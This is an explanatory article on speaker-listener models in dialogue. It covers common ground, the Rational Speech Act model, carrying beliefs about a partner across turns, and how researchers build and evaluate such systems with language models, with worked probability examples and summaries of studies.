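# Whether language models track a listener's beliefs across dialogue turns: speaker-listener models and their evaluation

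## What is a model of the listener, and how does a speaker use one?

A speaker has a model of the listener when she keeps an estimate of what the other person knows, believes or takes her words to mean, and uses it to choose what to say. Linguists and psychologists have studied such estimates for decades. Artificial intelligence researchers have since taken up the subject because large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now hold long conversations with people who have information the program lacks and who sometimes misread its output.

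In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) quotes a real exchange in which the speaker's reply depends on what he thinks the listener has understood. Roger asks Nina, with a pause and a stumble, whether she and her husband have a car. Nina hesitates and replies, "Have a car?" Roger says "Yeah," and Nina says "No." Roger's "Yeah" confirms his own question, because Nina caught most of it but was unsure of the end. If she had replied "Whose husband?", he would have needed to explain whom he meant, and if she had said "No" at once, "Yeah" would have made no sense. To choose his second utterance, Roger needs a guess about what Nina has understood as well as his own knowledge. Tracking a listener means revising that guess each time the listener speaks.

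### Three claims in one phrase

The statement "this language model tracks its listener's beliefs" can mean three different things, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind.

The external claim concerns a program built around the language model. The program stores the beliefs as explicit numbers and uses the language model only to propose or score sentences. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes one such system, in which the language model generates possible utterances and separate calls to the model estimate how likely the context is given each one. The system then uses Bayes' rule, discussed below, to sample its final utterance. Reading the code is enough to establish whether such a system reasons about its listener, but experiments are needed to test whether its numbers are accurate.

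The behavioural claim is that the model's choices match those of a speaker who held such beliefs. It does not specify what produces those choices.

The internal claim is that the network represents what its partner believes in the numbers it computes between input and output, and that this representation affects its output. The two parts need separate evidence, because a researcher might read the partner's belief off those numbers and then find that altering them doesn't change the output.

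In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that much of the disagreement over whether language models have a theory of mind comes from confusing two claims, that a model matches people's behaviour and that it matches the computation behind that behaviour. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others, and to use them to predict what others will do or decide how to act. The two claims differ in the same way for multiplication, where a program that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as a person who can multiply, for every pair of numbers in the table, but has no method of multiplying. They argue that most of the positive findings are about models' answers, while most of the negative ones come from altered test items meant to expose a different method.

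Hu and colleagues want evaluations to test whether a model computes mental states the way people do. The internal claim doesn't require this, since a network could represent a partner's beliefs and use them in a way that no human brain does. They also mention work in which a symbolic program outside the language model reasons about beliefs, which raises scores. Such a gain is good evidence for the external claim, but it doesn't show what the language model does by itself.

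### Common ground and reference games

Roger and Nina are repairing their common ground, which is what the partners in a conversation take each other to know and accept for the purposes of that conversation. Utterances depend on common ground and also change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* points out that "She did it" makes little sense until the listener can tell who "she" is and what "it" was.

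Common ground requires people to share a belief and also to recognize that they share it. In Clark's example, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting, believe that both of them expect it, and believe that this too is mutual. Written out as a list (each has the information, each has the information that each has it, and so on), these conditions never end, and the first four lines alone contain 30 separate propositions for two people and 120 for three. Clark thinks it is obvious that nobody works through such a list mentally. People can instead rely on a shared basis, here the spoken agreement, from which each can tell all at once that the other knows. The same regress arises in formal models of conversation, and most of the models below handle it by stopping after a step or two.

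Clark also distinguishes communal common ground, which comes from belonging to a group such as paediatricians or English speakers, from personal common ground, which two people build by doing things together, above all by talking. This distinction matters when testing a language model, because a model may explain itself well to nearly every English speaker by relying on what English speakers generally know. Tracking a listener's beliefs involves personal common ground, which differs for each partner and grows during the conversation.

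It is hard to say what the right utterance was in a real conversation, so researchers often use a reference game, in which one partner describes something so that the other can pick it out. In the standard form described in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022), both players see the same set of objects or pictures, but only the speaker knows which one is meant, and the listener has to guess. One well-known version shows three colour swatches, where even a simple phrase such as "plain blue" can pick out different swatches depending on the other two.

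A private meaning is information that one partner has and the other cannot see. The target is the answer that the partners are trying to reach together. In a simple reference game, these are the same, because the speaker privately knows which object is meant and the listener must identify that object. They differ in a medical consultation, for example, where the patient's private meaning is a set of symptoms and the target is a diagnosis that neither person has at the start.

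### Probability, Bayes' rule and entropy

To compute with a belief, a model represents it as a probability distribution, which gives each possibility a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. For example, after asking his question, Roger might assign a probability of 0.8 to Nina having understood it and 0.2 to her not having understood it.

A speaker can use Bayes' rule to revise such a distribution when evidence arrives. The speaker multiplies the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that people who have understood a question repeat part of it back one time in twenty, and people who have not understood do so half the time. Nina repeats "Have a car?" The product is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for "understood" and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for "not understood". After rescaling,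 Roger's confidence that Nina understood has dropped from 0.8 to about 0.29, and confirming the phrase is now a better move than waiting for an answer. His distribution is an example of a partner belief, which is one partner's probability distribution over the other's private meaning.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a distribution contains. For probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measured in bits. Two equally likely possibilities give 1 bit and a certainty gives 0. If somebody has one of three objects in mind (a blue square, a blue circle or a green square), and each is equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits.

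Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty left about one thing once another is known. If someone reveals the colour of the object, there is a 2/3 chance that it is blue, which leaves two candidates and 1 bit of uncertainty, and a 1/3 chance that it is green, which leaves no uncertainty. The conditional entropy of the object given its colour is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or about 0.67 bits. The basic form of information gain, a score for listeners, is the initial uncertainty minus the conditional entropy. This score needs some care when the data come from real dialogues.

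### The Rational Speech Act model for a single turn

The best-known mathematical account of how a speaker uses a model of the listener is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, in which a speaker choosing words and a listener interpreting them each reason about the other. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012), a one-page paper in *Science*, introduced the model, which has since been applied to irony, metaphor, vagueness and much else. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) clearly explains the basic version, using the three objects above. The speaker may say one word, either "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

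The model starts from a lexicon, a table or function that specifies which utterances fit which meanings. The entry for meaning $m$ and utterance $u$ is $l(m,u)$. For "blue", the entry is 1 for the blue square and the blue circle and 0 for the green square. Entries for the other three words are assigned the same way.

On top of the lexicon sits the literal listener, $L_0$, who combines prior beliefs $P(m)$ with the plain meaning of the words and does not reason about the speaker at all:

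$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto l(m,u)\,P(m)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". To get the probabilities, we compute the right-hand side for every meaning and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, a literal listener who hears "blue" assigns probability 0.5 to the blue square and 0.5 to the blue circle. After hearing "circle" instead, the listener assigns probability 1 to the blue circle.

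The speaker, $S_1$, knows which object she means and tries out each word on the literal listener in her head:

$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(m \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The literal listener is her model of the listener, and the logarithm scores each word by the probability that this listener would give the right object after hearing it. $C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly she prefers helpful utterances. With $\alpha$ at 1 and no cost, she uses each word in proportion to the probability it would give the right object. For the blue circle, that probability is 1 for "circle" and 0.5 for "blue", so she says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. For the blue square, it is 0.5 for both "blue" and "square", so she uses each half the time.

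Last comes the pragmatic listener, $L_1$, who also asks why the speaker chose these words over others. This is Bayes' rule again, with the speaker's habits as the evidence term:

$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Suppose the speaker says "blue". She would have said it with probability 1/2 if she meant the blue square, and 1/3 if she meant the blue circle, because she had a better word for the circle. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle.

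| Word heard | Literal listener: blue square / blue circle / green square | Pragmatic listener: blue square / blue circle / green square |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0 |
| "square" | 0.5 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0 / 0.4 |
| "circle" | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| "green" | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

The shift from 0.5 to 0.6 is modest, lowering the entropy for a listener who hears "blue" only from 1 bit to 0.97 bits. Nothing in the lexicon favours the square, so the preference comes entirely from the listener's reasoning about what else the speaker could have said.

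The size of the shift depends on alpha. When alpha is 2, the pragmatic listener who hears "blue" assigns a probability of 0.71 to the blue square. When alpha is 4, the probability rises to 0.89, because the speaker would almost never use "blue" for the circle. As alpha falls towards 0, the speaker picks at random among the words that are true of her object, and the listener's probability returns to 0.5. The speaker never says anything false when alpha is above 0, since a false word scores the logarithm of zero. Scontras and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners assume speakers to be truthful, informative and brief. The basic RSA speaker is required to be truthful, and alpha sets how strongly she prefers words that are informative and brief.

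A word's cost can cancel the inference. If "circle" has a cost of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and the other words have a cost of zero, the weight of "circle" is halved, and a speaker who means the blue circle says "blue" as often as "circle". The listener can no longer infer anything from her not saying "circle", so the probabilities return to 0.5 and 0.5.

Prior beliefs can also overturn this inference. If the pragmatic listener thinks, before hearing a word, that the blue circle is more than one and a half times as likely to be the topic as the blue square, the listener will take "blue" to mean the circle, provided that the literal listener the speaker imagines has a uniform prior. Common ground enters the model through the prior. Frank and Goodman treated the prior as the salience of each object in its context and measured it by asking people.

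Researchers change these parts freely. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank (2016) model a speaker who is unsure of the facts by averaging each utterance's score over the states she considers possible. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of how language models handle sentences like "it is raining but I don't believe it", replaces the test of truth in the speaker's rule with a test of whether the norms of the speech act would permit her to say the sentence.

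Goodman and Frank explain that the model is called rational because its listener assumes a rational speaker. The name makes no claim about how real speakers behave, and they cite plenty of evidence that people are egocentric and prone to error. The listener that the speaker reasons about, $L_0$, knows the language and has a prior, but it would be the same for any partner.

### How well the model fits people

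In the original experiment, Frank and Goodman showed people sets of three objects and asked each person for a single judgement. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for an object. Another group of 263 heard a word and bet on which object it referred to. A third group heard that the speaker had used a word they did not know, and their responses gave the prior. The speaker formula correlated with the bets on words at 0.98. The listener formula, using the measured prior, correlated with the bets on objects at 0.99, and at 0.87 after excluding cases where the model predicted 0 or 100 per cent.

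These results are weaker evidence that listeners reason about speakers than they look. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) compared RSA with a literal listener that used the measured prior but did no reasoning about the speaker. Across three new experiments, RSA fitted people's choices no better than this baseline did. Part of the reason lies in the original materials. In about a third of the trials, the word fitted only one object, so everyone got it right. In about 40 per cent, reasoning could not determine which object the speaker meant. Only around 17 per cent were like the blue square, where thinking about the speaker's alternatives favours a single object.

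The other part of the reason is the prior. Sikos and colleagues reprint data from a replication with a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, in which 12, 30 and 58 per cent of people respectively chose each object before they had a usable word. Put those figures into the formulas above, and on hearing "green" the literal listener gives the green circle 0.29. The pragmatic listener with alpha at 1 gives it 0.38. Both models still bet on the square, so on this trial they barely differ, and a high correlation for one will be a high correlation for the other. (People in fact chose the circle 64 per cent of the time, further than either model would go. On hearing "circle" they mostly chose the salient blue one. Sikos and colleagues call the pattern mixed, which seems fair.)

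These results do not refute RSA as a description of what an ideal partner would do. But they show that even a correlation of 0.99 can be weak evidence that speakers use a model of the listener, even when the speakers are humans, who do have beliefs about others. A good fit supports both a listener model and a simpler rule unless the test includes enough cases where their predictions differ.

### What the recursion climbs towards

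A speaker can also use the pragmatic listener, $L_1$, as her model of the listener. Another listener can then reason about that speaker, and so on. In the three-object game, this next listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.6 for $L_1$. Many researchers supposed that each round improves communication, so that repeated rounds approach the best possible understanding.

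Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that it climbs something else. The quantity is

$$\mathcal{G}_\alpha = H_S(U \mid M) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\log L(m \mid u) - C(u)\big]$$

where $H_S(U \mid M)$ is the speaker's conditional entropy and the rest is alpha times the listener's expected value, averaged over the meanings and words that the speaker produces.

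The conditional entropy measures how unpredictable the speaker's word remains to somebody who already knows what she means. It rewards a speaker for spreading her choices over many words. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret this as saving effort, because saying whatever comes to mind doesn't require the precision of always finding the one best word. The expected value rewards words that leave the listener confident of the right meaning and penalizes words that are harder to produce. The two terms conflict, and alpha sets how much weight the expected value gets relative to the entropy.

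The proof optimizes one partner at a time while holding the other fixed. With the listener fixed, setting the derivative of $\mathcal{G}_\alpha$ to zero gives the RSA speaker formula as the maximum. The best listener for that speaker is the one who applies Bayes' rule. Each half-step of the recursion therefore raises the objective or leaves it unchanged. With the three objects, $\alpha = 1$ and base-2 logarithms, the objective is 0.390 after the speaker adjusts to the literal listener, 0.406 after the pragmatic listener adjusts to the speaker, and 0.411 after the speaker adjusts again.

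Expected value, the part of the objective that measures understanding, can fall during the recursion. The listener's half-step never lowers it, but the speaker's can, because she may give up some expected value for more entropy. In a simulation with three meanings, three words and a lexicon in which every word fits every meaning to some degree, expected value rose over the rounds with alpha at 1.2 and fell with alpha at 0.9. The recursion also doesn't always maximize the objective as a whole. The proof guarantees only that the objective's value settles at a local optimum, which may be lower than the value another speaker and listener could reach.

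A result from Zaslavsky and colleagues explains the change of direction around an alpha of 1. They assume equally likely meanings, no penalty on any utterance, as many words as meanings and no zeros in the lexicon. They show that the best pair under this objective is a speaker who talks at random and a listener who ignores her when alpha is below 1, and a perfect code with one word for each meaning when alpha is above 1. Alpha can therefore determine whether long reasoning leads to communication at all, as well as sharpen an existing preference. This effect is weaker when the lexicon has zeros, as with the three objects, because a speaker who chose words completely at random would sometimes say something false.

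The reward for randomness can also make the speaker behave implausibly. If the vocabulary includes a word that fits everything, such as "friend" for a set of faces, and alpha is 0.5, the best RSA speaker uses all her words almost evenly. This tells the listener very little and doesn't look like an attempt to save effort. Zaslavsky and colleagues propose a variant that penalises the speaker for the number of bits her words carry about the meaning, and its speaker says "friend" every time. The two versions fit human data from a game with hats, glasses and moustaches about equally well (correlations of 0.98 for RSA and 0.97 for the variant), so these data don't show which is better. RSA fit best with one round of recursion and worse with more, which is some reason not to worry too much about where the recursion would end up.

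### A language model as the starting speaker

A lexicon that lists whether each word is true or false of each object is practical for four words and three objects, but nobody can write one for the sentences a patient might say to a doctor. A language model can assign a probability to any sentence in any context, and those probabilities can replace the lexicon.

The method needs a list of candidate utterances. The program writes the speaker's private meaning and the conversation so far into a prompt. The language model then supplies a probability for each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program multiplies these along a candidate sentence to get the probability of the whole. It does the same for every candidate on the list and rescales. If three candidates come out at 0.004, 0.003 and 0.001, the starting speaker uses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Estienne, Ben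 Zenou and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Rational Speech Act*, build their speaker for doctor–patient dialogues in this way, with LLaMA 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model by the standards of 2026. Writing $S_0$ for this literal speaker, the single-turn version of the next step is Bayes' rule:

$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto S_0(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

The literal listener computes how likely the language model would be to produce this sentence if the private meaning were $m$. The rest of the recursion is the same as before.

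A language model used as the literal speaker may not be strictly literal. It learns from text by people who chose their words with readers in mind, so its probabilities may already reflect some of the pragmatic reasoning that RSA is supposed to add. If they do, RSA's reasoning will add less to a language model than it adds to a table of truth values.

Other systems divide the work differently. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), the speaker must give a clue that places a hidden value on a scale. The language model's distribution over clues serves as the literal speaker, a language model is used a second time as the listener, and the program multiplies the two probabilities for each of 32 candidate clues. A clue that the speaker would produce with probability 0.6 but that leads the listener to the right value only 0.2 of the time gets a weight of 0.12. A rarer clue, produced with probability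 0.2, that works 0.9 of the time gets a higher weight of 0.18. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a paper on figurative language, has the model write the list of candidates itself. Base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-8B generate 50 alternatives for each context, and the probability of generating each one serves as a prior over utterances.

An RSA model's results depend partly on how good its starting speaker is. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) asked language models to rate how likely a speaker would be to use a given phrase about a price, and put the ratings into an RSA model. The result agreed with human interpretations better than the language models' direct answers did, but less well than a version that took only the prior beliefs from the language model and computed the speaker by formula. The language models seem to have been better at judging what things cost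 than at judging what people say about prices.

All these systems choose from a finite list of sentences, which Fried and colleagues name as a key limitation of RSA in general. If the most helpful sentence isn't on the list, the system can't produce it, however well it reasons about the listener. A good result must also be treated first as evidence for the external claim, since the program does the reasoning and the language model supplies the inputs.

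The other limitation in their survey is that, with few exceptions, researchers had applied the full recursive models only to single turns. A program can paste the earlier turns into the prompt, and the starting speaker will then respond to them. But the listener's last reply changes nothing in the equations above. The prior $P(m)$ is the same at the fifth turn as at the first, so an RSA speaker in Roger's place would have heard "Have a car?" without changing his beliefs about Nina.

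## How can a speaker carry beliefs about a listener from one turn to the next?

The simplest repair to the single-turn model is to stop resetting the prior. After each turn, the program takes the probabilities it has just computed and starts the next turn from them:

$$P_{t+1}(h) \propto P(e_t \mid h)\,P_t(h)$$

Here $h$ is what the speaker doesn't know about her partner, and $e_t$ is what the partner said or did at turn $t$. The program stores one number for each possible value of $h$, however long the conversation runs.

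Other designs store something else, such as the transcript, a public record of what the partners have agreed, or a neural network tuned to one person. All of them leave something out to keep the computation manageable. For example, Fried and colleagues describe models that handle repeated interaction by not computing what each partner thinks about the other's thoughts.

### Starting from the last posterior

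Achimova, Eisemann and Butz (2020), in *Bayesian inference in dialogue*, compared this kind of updating with human judgements. Participants saw which object a listener picked after hearing a word that could fit several objects, then inferred the listener's preferences. For example, a listener who hears "red" and picks a red striped cloud over a red spotted circle may like clouds or stripes. Each round had four such trials, and the RSA model used the posterior from one trial as the prior for the next. It predicted people's inferences better than either a uniform baseline or a version that started afresh on every trial. The study appeared only as an abstract, without numerical results, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

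A program that forgets earlier turns can misjudge what a listener prefers. Suppose a listener ranks three shapes and always picks the one she likes best from those offered. There are six possible rankings. If she picks a cloud over a circle, three remain. If she then picks the circle over a square, only one remains: cloud, circle, square. A program that has forgotten the first choice still has three possible rankings after the second. The circle comes first in two of them, so the program wrongly guesses that it is her favourite.

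People sometimes make this mistake too. Achimova, Scontras and colleagues (2023), in *Active Iterative Social Inference in Multi-Trial Signaling Games*, gave 55 people a similar task with simulated listeners. Participants identified the favourite in only half of the rounds when they had to chain the evidence, as with the cloud, circle and square, but in 86 per cent when the trials compared the favourite directly with each rival. Some participants ranked the middle option first because it had won most recently, although the effect of trial order was marginal (p = 0.064) and the word "favourite" in the instructions may have misled them.

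In a second experiment, 95 people (after exclusions) chose the words themselves, and success on the harder rounds rose to 72 per cent. Those who chose informative, ambiguous words learned the most. An unambiguous word leaves the listener no choice, so her response reveals nothing about her. An ordinary RSA speaker would never choose an ambiguous word on purpose, because it chooses words only to be understood.

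People carry evidence forward from one turn to the next, but they lose some of it. Strict Bayesian updating holds on to evidence too firmly, because once a possibility's probability reaches zero, no later evidence can raise it. This is a problem when partners contradict each other or change their minds.

### Keeping common ground apart from private beliefs

In the single-turn model, one prior stands both for what the listener believes and for what the partners jointly take for granted. Anderson (2021), in *Tell Me Everything You Know*, separates the two. Each participant has a private probability distribution over possible situations, and another distribution represents the common ground, which starts out uniform. On each turn, the speaker draws a situation from her own beliefs and uses RSA to choose a sentence, with the common ground as the listener's prior. The program then adds a fraction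 of the pragmatic listener's conclusion to the common ground:

$$CG_{t+1}(w) \propto CG_t(w) + \lambda\,L_1(w \mid u_t)$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ limits the damage that any one misunderstanding can do. Anderson's examples mostly set it to 0.2.

In one example, two people, A and B, are working out which friend they have in mind. Ina and Katie study astronomy, while Nancy and Sally study German. Katie and Nancy like being outdoors, and the other two prefer being indoors. A thinks it is Nancy and says, "They study a humanity." Strict updating would give Nancy and Sally a probability of 0.5 each and permanently rule out Katie. With a learning rate of 0.2, an alpha of 1 and four possible sentences, Nancy and Sally rise from 0.25 to 0.29, and Ina and Katie fall to 0.21. B thinks it is Katie and replies, "They like being outdoors." Nancy then rises to 0.35 and Katie to 0.24.

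The listener's private beliefs shift in the same way, but at their own rate. A low rate describes a sceptic, or someone who accepts a claim for the sake of the conversation but privately doubts it. The rate can also depend on the entropy of the listener's beliefs, so that an undecided person learns more from a confident one than the confident one learns from them. If the two people start with opposite views and update at the same fixed rate, each ends up about equally inclined towards Nancy and Katie.

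Anderson also drops the assumption of a single common ground that both participants can access. Each participant instead keeps a copy, and the copies can differ because listeners interpret sentences through their own beliefs. The model can therefore represent two people leaving a conversation with different ideas of what they agreed. In a simulation where A is sure of Nancy and B has no opinion, A's copy favours Nancy more strongly than B's does after B's first turn.

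Unlike a single-turn speaker, a speaker in a dialogue with several turns must also choose what to talk about. A speaker with no opinion draws a situation at random and may contradict what her partner has just said, so that the common ground swings back and forth. To prevent this, Anderson sets a confidence threshold, and a speaker passes if nothing she believes meets it. A speaker who finds both Katie and Nancy plausible may also keep describing Katie long after her partner has understood the point. Anderson therefore weights each situation by how far the speaker's own probability for it exceeds the common ground's. The threshold is still necessary because, with this weighting alone, a speaker with no opinion would favour whatever her partner had just argued against.

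All of this is simulation, with no human data. The design also doesn't fully track the listener, because the speaker's model of the listener is the common ground itself. A has no separate estimate of what B privately thinks, so A can't distinguish a B who is convinced from a B who goes along with everything while believing none of it. Anderson's own reservation is that the speaker still picks the best sentence for one situation, when a speaker in a long conversation should arguably pick the one that most reduces the entropy of the common ground.

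### Running RSA afresh on the transcript

Another approach, which language models make easy, is to start RSA afresh at each turn. The program gives the language model the dialogue so far, uses the model's output as the lexicon or the starting speaker, and runs ordinary RSA on top. At the next turn it discards the resulting probabilities, adds the new sentence to the transcript and repeats the process. Estienne and colleagues describe earlier multi-turn RSA systems as working this way.

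This method can keep every word of the dialogue in its prompt and still have no explicit belief about the partner, because its prior over private meanings never changes. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to wheeze or not. The patient's first answer is four times as likely if she wheezes, and her second, given the first, is twice as likely if she doesn't. Together, the answers favour wheezing by four to two, a probability of 2/3. A program that returns to equal odds before the second answer uses only the second ratio and arrives at 1/3, even though the first answer is still in its prompt.

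The language model may make up for some of this if it represents the patient's condition internally and its probabilities reflect that. But the probabilities might equally reflect a pattern in its training text, such as doctors seldom asking the same question twice. A history-dependent rule can work with very little information. For a card game, Estienne and colleagues use a lexicon that forbids naming a card position that has already come up, unless it was the last one mentioned. This rule makes the dialogue more orderly without estimating what cards anybody holds.

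They also object on mathematical grounds. Running RSA this way maximizes an objective that treats the new utterance and the whole past dialogue as one joint choice, but a speaker at the fifth turn can no longer change the first four.

A dialogue agent can do well without tracking what its partner sees. *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (Fried, Chiu and Klein, 2021) describes an agent for a game in which each player sees seven grey dots, shares between four and six of them with the partner, and must agree with the partner on one. The agent stores an encoding of the words so far and a separate memory for each dot in its own view. At each turn it proposes dots to mention and ways to describe them, then scores each proposal partly by whether a simulated listener could find the dots. This listener is given the agent's own dots, because the agent has no estimate of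 the partner's. With human partners, the agent still succeeded 50 per cent more often, in relative terms, than an earlier system, and several parts of its design contributed to the gain.

### Learning how a partner uses words

A speaker can also be unsure what words mean to her partner. A patient may at first have to describe a medicine bottle to a visiting nurse by its colour, label and location, and a week later say only "back meds". Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, treat this as inference about a partner's personal version of the language, $\theta_i$:

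$$P(\theta_i \mid D_i, \Theta) \propto P(D_i \mid \theta_i)\,P(\theta_i \mid \Theta)$$

$\Theta$ is what speakers of the language have in common, and $D_i$ is the history with this partner. Nobody can apply Bayes' rule exactly to the weights of a neural network, so Hawkins and colleagues approximate it by training. They start with an image-captioning network, a small recurrent model of a kind that predates current language models, and after each trial they take six small training steps on that trial. These steps make the partner's description more probable for the right picture and less suitable for the other pictures on display. A penalty discourages changes to the captions of unrelated images.

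In the main experiment, 57 people each described four very similar images to the network, six times per image. The network picked the right image 37 per cent of the time at first and 93 per cent by the end, where chance is 25 per cent. To check whether the speakers had simply learned to write clearer descriptions, Hawkins and colleagues replayed the recorded messages to a copy of the network that never adapted, and its accuracy stayed just above chance throughout. This is good evidence that adaptation produced the gain, but nobody played live with the copy, so we don't know how much people would have compensated for its failure to adapt.

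The method also works when the network is the speaker. With 53 human listeners, it began with captions like "a living room filled with lots of furniture" and came down to "living room", training only after the listener had chosen correctly. Two components turned out to matter a good deal:

- The penalty protects the rest of the language. Without it, accuracy on other sets of images fell by 10 per cent after adaptation, compared with 2 per cent when it was in place.
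- After each success, the network also trains on the noun phrases inside the longer description, and this is how it finds sensible short names. A version with a plain penalty on length cut off the ends of its sentences instead and was left with "a couple".

The program carries forward a single set of adjusted weights, with no list of hypotheses about the partner and no measure of uncertainty. A related model called CHAI, from *From partners to populations* (2021), keeps that uncertainty by representing what words may mean to each partner as a probability distribution. What it learns from several partners gradually changes its starting assumptions about a new one. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, summarize CHAI as RSA with added rules for updating beliefs after each interaction. Hawkins and colleagues adjust a network's weights instead because, they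 say, Bayesian models of this kind scale poorly to natural language.

### Planning several messages ahead

The speakers described so far choose one utterance at a time. That can be a mistake when speaking takes time and the situation keeps changing. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) simulates an assistant that sends alerts to a person overseeing four drones. Each drone has six properties, such as altitude and battery level, and two to four of these 24 properties become dangerous within seven time steps. A precise alert like "Drone 4 battery level is low" takes three steps, during which the assistant can send nothing else. "Beep" takes one step, but it helps only a user who can guess what it refers to.

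For each property, the assistant predicts the user's belief with the rule

$$b_t(v) = a_t\,\mathbf{1}[v = s_t] + (1 - a_t)\,b_{t-1}(v)$$

where $s_t$ is the true value, the bracketed term is 1 for that value and 0 for any other, and $a_t$ is the attention that the message draws to the property. If the user gave the true value a probability of 0.2 and the message draws attention of 0.7, the new probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The assistant's score at each step is the sum of the probabilities that the user gives to the true values of the dangerous properties. It searches the possible message sequences for the one with the highest total over seven steps.

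Das and colleagues compared four versions in 800 simulated trials. The baseline updated beliefs over time but assumed a generic user and chose each message for its immediate benefit. One version added the particular user's beliefs, another added planning, and the full version, which had both, scored highest. Planning contributed somewhat more than user beliefs did (regression coefficients of 0.31 and 0.22), and each helped more when the other was present. The gains were largest when there were many dangers or they arose close together.

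In one scenario, four dangers arise in quick succession and the user already expects the first two. The baseline sends two long alerts, covers two dangers and scores 9.65. The full version beeps, says "Altitude", and gives a long alert only for a problem the user doesn't expect, scoring 12.29.

It is not very surprising that the full version won, because it searches for the sequence with the highest score and the comparison uses that same score. The comparison is more informative about how much each component adds and under what conditions. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant has perfect information about the user's awareness and the future state of the drones, which no real assistant would have. The simulated user also never replies, so the assistant predicts a listener's beliefs several steps ahead but gets no feedback when its predictions are wrong.

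### A game in which both players have secrets

In *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018) had already combined planning with a partner who answers. In their game, InfoJigsaw, two players see the same six objects, which differ in colour, shape and position. Each object also has a letter that only one player can see and a digit that only the other can see. Together they have to find one object, such as the one marked B2. They take turns sending messages of at most two words, and either can end the game by clicking on an object.

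In a game with one square and two circles, for example, a player can learn more than one thing from a single word. The letter player says "square", so her partner infers that the square probably has a B. The digit player can see that the square doesn't have a 2, so she says "circle". The letter player learns from this that a circle has a 2 and that the square doesn't, since otherwise her partner would have clicked on it. She clicks on the circle with the B and wins.

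The model gives each player a partner belief and revises it whenever the partner acts:

$$p^k_j(s_{-j} \mid s_j, a_{1:t}) \propto \pi^{k-1}_{-j}(a_t \mid s_{-j}, a_{1:t-1})\;p^k_j(s_{-j} \mid s_j, a_{1:t-2})$$

In this formula, $s_j$ is player $j$'s private meaning, $s_{-j}$ is the partner's, and $a_{1:t}$ is both players' actions up to turn $t$. The last term is the player's belief after the partner's previous turn, so the old posterior again becomes the new prior. The term before it is the probability that a partner with that private meaning would have acted this way, according to a model in which the partner reasons one level lower, at $k-1$. A level-0 player takes words literally, so "circle" means only that some circle could be the goal. To choose an action, the player estimates each option's expected payoff over the next two actions, averaged over what the partner might be able to see.

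Khani and colleagues recruited 200 pairs of people online. The 168 pairs who finished played ten games each and found the right object in 7.5 of them on average. They didn't improve with practice. In the 1,259 of these 1,680 games that used common words, the model predicted human actions better than a baseline that picked valid moves at random, and better than a model of a speaker who conveys as much information as possible on every turn.

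Removing the model's reasoning about the partner's strategy lowered the average log-likelihood per action by 0.21, which means that the model gave people's actual choices about a fifth less probability. Removing its ability to look ahead lowered the average by 0.05. But a version that kept only the last utterance predicted people's actions slightly better overall than the version with the full history. The full history helped only after the third time step, when removing it lowered the average by 0.15.

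Khani and colleagues suspect that inference over the whole history adds noise when the game doesn't require it. The games were also short, averaging just under three actions each, including the final click. Most ended before remembering earlier turns could have helped much, so a test built from such games would have made belief tracking seem useless.

### What each design stores, and what it costs

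| Design | What the program stores between turns | Do both partners have secrets? | How the computation grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior as next prior (Achimova and colleagues) | A probability for each possible preference | No, only the listener's preferences are unknown | Possibilities × utterances, the same at every turn |
| Common ground and private beliefs (Anderson) | The common ground and each participant's beliefs | Yes | The same product, repeated for each copy of the common ground |
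| RSA on the transcript (Estienne and colleagues on earlier systems) | The words so far | They can, but the program keeps no belief about them | The language model scores every utterance for every private meaning, with a prompt that lengthens each turn |
| Continual adaptation (Hawkins and colleagues) | Network weights tuned to one partner | No, only the speaker knows the target | Training steps × size of the network, with separate weights for each partner |
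| Planned alerts (Das and colleagues) | The user's predicted belief about each property | No, the assistant knows everything | Exponentially with the number of steps planned |
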